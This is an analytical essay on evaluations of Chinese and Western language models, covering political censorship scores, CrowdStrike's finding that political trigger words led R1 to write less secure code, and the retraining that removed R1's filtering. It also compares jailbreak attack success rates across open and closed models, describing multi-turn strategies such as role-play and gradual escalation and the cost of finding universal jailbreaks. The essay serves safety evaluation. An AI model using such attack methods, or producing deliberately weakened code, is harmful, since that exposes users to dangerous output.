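In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested for slant instead of refusals. It asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

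Ticong reports underlying rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was about four times as high as the American models' in Chinese but only about twice as high in English. If these rates come from the 190 questions, the English gap of two or three percentage points amounts to talking points in only four to six more answers.

The American models also scored above zero, possibly because Western developers train on text that includes Chinese state media. Research described in Fortune (2026) points to this kind of influence but doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any Western model.

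CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking explains the score. CAISI listed Communist Party talking points for each question and worked out what percentage of them the model's answer agreed with. The final score is the average over all the questions. If question i has n_i talking points, and the answer agrees with a_i of them, the score for N questions is

(a₁/n₁ + a₂/n₂ + … + a_N/n_N) / N

On this test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, where it was about as censored as R1-0528, and about 7% in English. NIST describes it as minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

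The score measures the share of talking points that a model repeats, so a score of 26% doesn't mean that 26% of the answers were slanted. If every question has four talking points, a model that repeats one in every answer scores 25%, and so does a model that repeats all four in the quarter of its answers that deal with certain subjects and none in the rest.

It is also unclear how CAISI scores refusals. If a bare refusal counts as agreeing with no talking points, a model that refused every question could score 0% and appear uncensored.

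CAISI added questions and talking points between its DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking evaluations. It warns against comparing the two sets of scores, which include 26% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 12% for DeepSeek V3.1.

Other audits also find a stronger slant in Chinese. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* discusses a test by SpeechMap.ai, which put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models, and says that the models favour the state's position more when users ask in Chinese. Pan and Xu found that models also refuse more often in Chinese. An English-only audit could therefore miss much of what Chinese speakers see, wherever they live.

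Enkrypt AI measured refusals and slant separately. It reported that DeepSeek-Chat, a non-reasoning model, effectively refused 88% of questions on certain sensitive incidents. R1 answered more often but took China's side in 114 of 125 queries about China, so counting only refusals would make it look more open than DeepSeek-Chat.

The next table compares the main methods.

| Audit | What counted as filtering | What the method can miss |
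|---|---|---|
| Webster | a reply with no written reasoning | refusals and slanted answers that come after reasoning |
| Naseh and colleagues | a refusal or a stock pro-China statement | a slant in the model's own words |
| Pan and Xu | short replies with refusal phrases, and answers without the key facts | one-sided answers that include the key facts |
| CAISI | agreement with listed talking points | possibly refusals, and answers that only leave things out |

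### Political words and insecure code

A model's political training might also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The American security company CrowdStrike tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave R1 a set of 50 programming tasks and varied one line of the model's standing instructions, which might say that the code was for a bank or for a company based in Taiwan. Testing 121 versions of the line, with five attempts at each task per version, took 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran the full model from its weights, so DeepSeek's own filters could not have affected the results.

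When the prompt had no added wording, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Another language model graded the code. CrowdStrike compared 85 of its grades with a person's and found that it identified vulnerable programs with 91% accuracy.

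The Tibet result comes from 250 programs, of which 68 had flaws. If the true rate had stayed at 19%, one version of the line would produce 68 or more flawed programs only about once in 1,000 times. But CrowdStrike tried 121 versions. If the programs were independent, the chance that at least one version would do this badly by luck is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^121 ≈ 11%

The Tibet figure alone is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the added line mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. CrowdStrike doesn't give the rates for those versions or say whether its significance tests accounted for the number of comparisons. It also doesn't report how the added lines affected the security of the American models' code, so some of the lines may have made that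 code less secure too.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but did not include checks to keep out unauthorized users. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before these refusals, its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program and sometimes a remark that the group was sensitive. Promptfoo's method would have counted these replies as uncensored because they contain reasoning.

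CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave R1 negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", and that these affected the code it wrote. Researchers call a similar effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules, which implies an intention that CrowdStrike's experiment could not establish.

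One simpler possibility is that a mention of Tibet makes R1 reason less about a programming task, which might make its code worse without any hostility towards Tibetans. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models generally write safer code than non-reasoning models of the same size, and R1 tends to skip its reasoning on political questions. Comparing the length of R1's reasoning with and without the sensitive words would test this explanation.

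An experiment by Naseh and colleagues makes such side effects more plausible. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning and added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers added, the model gave censored responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly changed. But it also started to censor other political subjects, and it sometimes answered unrelated science questions without reasoning first. So a small amount of political training can change how a model handles other tasks, even when its benchmark scores look normal.

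### Removing the filtering from R1

Because R1's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to train the filtering out. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so and released the result as R1-1776. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics, put together 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these to train R1 further. Perplexity said that the new model kept R1's reasoning ability.

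Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 prompts to R1-1776 through Perplexity's API and found no refusals or stock statements, so the retraining worked completely by their measure. Their jailbreak of the original R1 still left 215 prompts without a proper answer.

For 600 of the prompts, the team asked two OpenAI models whether R1-1776 or the jailbroken R1 gave the more accurate answer. GPT-4.1 chose the jailbroken R1 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

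The judges chose between pairs of answers, so their preferences don't show how many of R1-1776's answers contained errors. The judges could also be wrong, and the paper doesn't describe anyone checking the answers by hand. But the result makes sense, because retraining a model to answer every question about Chinese dissidents doesn't give it more knowledge about them, and it may start to invent details that fit the kind of answer it has learned to give.

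Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge which answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, and it chose the jailbroken R1 70% of the time. They treat this as a sign that R1-1776 may have a bias of its own. That conclusion depends on accepting an American model as the neutral standard on Chinese politics, which is debatable.

Testing R1-1776 could also help explain CrowdStrike's result. If political training caused R1's insecure code, R1-1776 should write safer code for a Tibetan customer, because that training has been largely undone. If the flaws remained, the cause would more likely be something else.

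### Why filtering and harm refusals need separate scores

A single refusal rate can hide whether a model refuses questions about politics or about weapons. Suppose half the questions in a test are about Chinese politics and half are about making weapons. A model that refuses 90% of the political questions and 10% of the weapons questions has an overall refusal rate of 50%. A model that does the reverse has the same overall rate, although it is much safer and more informative.

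DeepSeek's R1-0528 ranked highest for censorship among the models CAISI evaluated, yet it answered nearly every malicious request when a common jailbreak was used. The censorship shows that DeepSeek can train a model to avoid a subject, so a general inability to teach refusals doesn't explain R1-0528's weakness on harmful requests.

Separate scores are also necessary because evaluators disagree about which answers are good. Ying and colleagues' test counts some political answers as unsafe under its category for core socialist values, while CAISI's test penalises a model for repeating the Communist Party's talking points. A frank answer about Taiwan could therefore lower a model's safety score in China and improve its censorship score in the United States. A general safety score that includes such questions depends partly on which political views the evaluator has adopted.

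Political and safety refusals can overlap in a single question, as they did in Promptfoo's prompts. Naseh and colleagues addressed this by removing anything that American models flagged as unsafe. This isolates political filtering better, but it makes the boundary between political and unsafe content depend on American models' classifications.

Anyone who retrains a Chinese model to remove its political filtering needs to test both its political answers and its responses to harmful requests. Training a model to stop refusing questions about Tibet could also weaken its refusals on explosives, which a test of political questions alone would miss. Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776 for censorship and accuracy but not for its response to harmful requests.

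CAISI published both kinds of result for DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro and its assessment of GLM-5.2 each left out at least one kind.

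## How much is due to openness and how much to the developer

DeepSeek's political filtering shows that it can teach a model to refuse, so inability doesn't explain its models' weaker refusals on dangerous subjects. DeepSeek may have put less effort into those subjects than its American rivals did, or its models may look worse mainly because anyone can run them without filters. Tests of other developers' open and closed models help distinguish between these explanations.

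### What each explanation predicts

If openness causes the gap, Western open-weight models should do about as badly as Chinese ones, and closed Chinese models should do much better than either.

If developers' priorities cause the gap, safety results should vary widely by developer among both open-weight and closed models. A developer that takes refusals seriously should get good results for its open-weight models too.

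Openness and the developer could each explain part of the variation in attack success rates (ASRs). Suppose that ASRs ranged from 30% to 90% among open-weight models and from 10% to 70% among closed ones. The 60-point range within each group would suggest that the developer matters, and the 20-point difference between the groups would suggest that openness does too.

### Eight open-weight models under multi-turn attack

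The best test of these predictions among open-weight models is Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which reports attacks on eight models from eight developers in China, the United States and France.

In the single-turn test, the researchers sent each model 1,024 prompts chosen at random from Cisco's private collection and scored each reply on its own. In the multi-turn test, an attacking model conversed with the target, usually for five to ten turns, and adapted its messages to the replies. The attacks covered 96 malicious goals and used five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded.

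| Model | Developer | Country | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | US | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | US | 6.4% | 39.7% |
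| Gemma 3 1B | Google | US | 15.3% | 25.9% |

All eight models are open-weight, so openness can't explain why their multi-turn rates range over 67 percentage points. The developer's country doesn't explain much either. The three Chinese models averaged 71% and the five Western ones 60%, but that difference could easily be chance, since 18 of the 56 possible groups of three models average at least as high as the Chinese group. On single-turn attacks, the Chinese models did slightly better, averaging 12.7% against 13.3% for the Western ones.

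The same four models were the most vulnerable under all five attack strategies. Each strategy succeeded at least 71% of the time on each of those four and less than 61% of the time on each of the other four.

The study's sample size is unclear. It mentions 499 conversations across all models, or about 62 per model, but it also reports that one strategy succeeded 94.78% of the time on Mistral's model, which requires at least 115 attempts. Even with only 62 conversations per model, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance can't account for the whole range.

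The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is a bigger concern. In Arrieta and colleagues' test, human reviewers rejected a larger share of GPT-3.5's "unsafe" verdicts on o3-mini than on R1. If it made similar mistakes here, the safer models' true rates of unsafe responses would be lower than the table shows, and the real differences between developers would be even larger.

Gemma's first place may also have little to do with safety. It has one billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as gpt-oss-20b, and a model that small may lose track of a long conversation before it produces anything harmful. Its single-turn rate was worse than Qwen's. A larger Google model, Gemma 2 9B, did no better than R1 under jailbreaks in the HarmBench comparison described earlier. Without Gemma, the multi-turn rates still span 53 percentage points.

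### Cisco's explanation by priorities

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to each laboratory's priorities for its model. They say Meta, Mistral and Alibaba put capability first and leave safety to whoever deploys the model. In their documents, Meta writes that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral acknowledges that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Google, in contrast, refers in its documents to "rigorous safety protocols".

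The developers' documents match the results to some extent. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious fine-tuning (retraining a public model for harmful purposes) less likely, and their models had an average multi-turn attack success rate of 52%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security in the reports that Cisco consulted, and their models averaged 86%. This 34-point difference is about three times the difference between Chinese and Western models. Z.ai published safety benchmark results and admitted "room for improvement", and its model's rate was 48%.

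This is suggestive, but Cisco inferred the priorities from the developers' documents and didn't measure them. The same document can support different inferences. For example, Meta wrote about preventing misuse of its model, which should count as a sign of concern for safety, yet the model did almost as badly as Mistral's. Cisco classed Meta as a capability-focused laboratory because of another passage. A fairer test would have someone rate the documents without knowing the attack results.

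Omissions from a technical report are also weak evidence about a developer's work. For DeepSeek, Cisco cited the December 2024 report on V3, but the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, published in *Nature* two months before Cisco's study, has a long appendix on safety.

### Open and closed models compared

Six months later, Conley and Chang ran a similar test on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used the same five multi-turn strategies but about twice as many single-turn prompts per model, and most of the models were newer. Together, the two studies cover open and closed models from non-Chinese developers, but only open models from Chinese developers.

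| Multi-turn ASR | Chinese developers | Western developers |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 48% (GLM-4.5-Air) to 86% (Qwen3-32B), 3 models | 26% (Gemma 3 1B) to 93% (Mistral Large 2), 5 models |
| Closed | empty: no model tested | 8% (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite) to 88% (xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off), 15 models |

Some Western open-weight models were at least as vulnerable as the Chinese ones, as expected if openness matters. But the closed Western models varied just as much as the open-weight ones, so a closed release doesn't guarantee a robust model. Attacks succeeded 73% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 11% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's rate was closer to DeepSeek V3.1's than to Claude's.

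The best closed models did better than the best open-weight ones, which might be an effect of openness. But Cisco tested the closed models later, and it tested almost twice as many of them, which gave it more chances to find a very good one. Conley and Chang say their results describe the base models, not finished products with content filters. If the developers' APIs still applied some of their own filtering, the closed models had an advantage that no open-weight model had.

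Comparing open and closed models from the same developer keeps the developer's general priorities roughly constant. The two available comparisons give opposite results. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had a multi-turn rate of 25%, 15 points better than gpt-oss-20b, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro did 47 points worse than the tiny Gemma. The models in each pair also differ in size and age, so neither comparison isolates the effect of openness.

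Turning reasoning on or off changed Grok 4.1 Fast's rate more than openness seems to have changed OpenAI's. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives rates of 88.3% with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. Both versions come from the same developer and are equally closed.

FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking closed models and found even larger differences among them. It ran the same automated attacks on four models, looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that developing an attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one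 this way would cost more than $14,000.

Those prices depend on FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might pay much less. But all four models are closed and American, so the differences between them must still come from something the developers did.

### The empty cell

Nobody has published a good comparison of closed Chinese models with the other three groups. Cisco's public leaderboard labels every model as open or closed, but in August 2026 all 17 models it included from five Chinese developers were open-weight.

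If openness explains the weak safety results, Chinese models without open weights should do better, but this has barely been tested. In Ying and colleagues' study, Tencent's hosted Hunyuan resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek-V3, but a filter or better training could explain the difference.

The China Media Project used an old technique to jailbreak Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is also available only as a hosted service. This is evidence in the other direction, but a few successful attempts don't show how often such attempts succeed.

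DeepSeek's hosted service could stand in for a closed model, because its users can't remove the filter. DeepSeek's own figures would put R1 among the best models in the table. But FAR.AI's attacks on V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API succeeded almost every time, which would put that model at the bottom. To fill the cell properly, Cisco or another evaluator would need to run its usual test on several hosted Chinese models, including some whose weights are also public.

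### Open-weight models with different results

Several other tests compare open-weight models with each other. The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models. None of the FlagEval team's jailbreaks worked on the larger gpt-oss, but some worked on DeepSeek V3.1. In Cisco's multi-turn test, V3.1 failed twice as often as the smaller gpt-oss.

F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, got a different result. It publishes a monthly index of resistance to common jailbreaks and similar attacks, where 100 is the best score. Its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave the larger gpt-oss model 72.8 and DeepSeek-R1 72.6 for November 2025, practically a tie.

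The index deserves less weight than the other two tests. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model scored 92 in May 2026, 78 in June and 93 in August, probably because F5 changed its attacks or scoring rather than because the model changed that much. The tables of jailbreak scores for February and April 2026 are also identical, which suggests that one of them is a mistake.

Even so, openness alone doesn't easily explain F5's scores. In August 2026, two open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (94.7) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (93.2), scored above OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Terra (90.6). When GPT-5 was new, CalypsoAI, which then published the index, saw a widening security gap between open and closed models, and the best Qwen model scored only 63. Alibaba's models were open-weight on both occasions, so openness doesn't explain their improvement.

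GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in CAISI's tests. All three developers face the same Chinese regulations and published their models' weights, so the difference probably comes from how they trained the models. However, in March 2026, F5 gave Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5, a score of 37.6, compared with 96.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai may have improved its safeguards between the two models, or different models may do better on each evaluator's tests.

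The company Holistic AI found an even wider range among Chinese models in a single test. According to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, the share of jailbreaks that each model resisted was:

| Model | Developer | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 100% |
| MiniMax M2, reasoning on | MiniMax | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Alibaba | 84% |
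| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 32% |

The five Chinese models are all open-weight, and the best of them matched Claude. The two Alibaba models are 52 points apart, although they have roughly the same number of parameters. "The developer's priorities" is therefore too broad a description if it suggests that a company takes equal care over the safety of all its models.

### What Chinese developers publish about safety

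Attack results are indirect evidence of how much a developer prioritizes safety, because a developer might try hard and fail. What developers publish about their own testing is also evidence.

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities and similar subjects if they applied to a named model, but not general statements that a company had tested its model for safety. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

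R1 illustrates the difference between the two smaller numbers. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, but its detailed safety results did not come out until September, after millions of people had used DeepSeek's app.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States, so its count doesn't show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, so a comparison of flagship models would probably favour them. But a count of every release could give any company a low score. If a company released a model in ten sizes and published safety results for only the largest, it would score 10%.

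SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests of its dangerous capabilities across cyber attacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful than the 3.6% figure because it concerns the models and risks that matter most and doesn't depend on how many minor versions a company releases.

### Company grades and model results

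The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese and Western companies. The institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. The next table shows the results alongside those of Cisco's multi-turn test of open-weight models. An overall score of 4.0 is an A.

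| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for current harms | Multi-turn ASR of its open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | not tested |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | 39.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 25.9% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | 87.0% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | 48.4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | 86.2% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | not tested |
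| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 79.7% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 92.8% |

The Chinese companies all rank in the lower half, but the French company Mistral came last. DeepSeek fell from a D in the previous edition to an F, as did the American company xAI. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one.

A company's overall score on the index is a poor guide to how well its model refuses, because most of the index covers other topics, such as whistleblowing policies, governance and plans for extreme risks. Z.ai and Alibaba have almost the same score, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Alibaba's model. Meta ranks well above both, but its model did worse than either of theirs. A company could train its model to refuse well and still fail because it hasn't published a safety framework.

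The grade for current harms is more relevant to this question, because it includes several benchmarks of model behaviour. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on it, and only slightly worse than OpenAI and Google. But the grade also covers privacy, military use and how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning. A company that publishes its weights can hardly do well on the last of these, so the index measures openness as well as the developer's priorities.

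Companies also score higher on the index when they disclose more. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

### Unpublished tests and Chinese rules

Chinese developers may test their models but keep the results private, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. Moonshot has mentioned internal evaluations in which its model refused most dangerous requests. The state research institute CAICT also tests models, and ChinAI reports that it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT's tests have identified serious risks, but it has anonymised most of the results it has reported, so SemiAnalysis would presumably not count them.

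So 3.6% is a minimum for how often Chinese companies test their models. It would still be the right figure for a hospital choosing a model, because the hospital can't use unpublished results. Private tests also don't change the results of attacks by outside testers.

Another reply is that Chinese law directs developers' efforts elsewhere. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish the risks of more capable models. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework describes dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators, but it imposes no duties linked to a model's capabilities. A company with a limited safety budget will naturally spend it on what regulators check, including political content.

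Chinese rules require some things that Western ones often don't. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised China's binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, which they thought gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

This reply is fair to the companies, but it supports the explanation based on developers' priorities. It offers a reason why a developer might put little effort into refusals about weapons or hacking, and doesn't suggest that the effort was greater than it looks. It also can't explain the differences between Chinese developers, since GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 were released under the same rules.

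### Two different claims about openness

Publishing a model's weights lets users run it without the developer's external filters and strip out its trained refusals. This is true of any open-weight model, however carefully its developer trained it. CAISI says in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those safeguards are.

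The other claim, that open-weight models are bad at refusing harmful requests as released, is true only of some developers' models. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to refuse well even though it was giving up control of the weights.

An attacker who can edit a model's weights cares mainly that the weights are public, because removing even good refusals would take only some extra work. But if a hospital runs R1 on a private server without a filter, the refusals DeepSeek trained into the model may be its only protection against a careless or malicious employee.

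It is tempting to ask what percentage of the gap comes from openness, but the question has no single answer. Let u be the share of jailbroken requests that a model answers unsafely without a filter, and s the share of those answers that a filter stops. The share of requests that get an unsafe answer is u when somebody runs the bare weights, and

u × (1 − s)

when the developer runs the model behind its filter. The filter therefore removes u × s, which is large for a badly trained model and small for a well-trained one.

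Suppose an open-weight model answers 80% of jailbroken requests. A closed rival would answer 10% without a filter, but its filter stops 95% of those answers, so it answers only 0.5% of requests. The gap is 79.5 percentage points. Putting the same filter around the open-weight model would cut its rate to 4%, closing 96% of the gap. Training the open-weight model to refuse as often as the rival does without its filter would cut its rate to 10%, closing 88% of the gap. Both calculations are correct, so the gap can be attributed mostly to openness, using the first, or mostly to the developer, using the second.

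The example assumes that a filter stops the same share of unsafe answers from either model. That was roughly true in DeepSeek's own results, where its filter stopped about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbroken requests and 94% of V3's.

Openness can also affect the developer's priorities. A company that plans to publish a model may decide that safety is the deployer's job, as Meta and Mistral seem to have done. The weak refusals then come from the developer's priorities, but those priorities exist partly because the model will be open. Attack success rates can't separate these causes, but a developer's internal plans might help if they showed whether it would have trained the model differently for a closed release.
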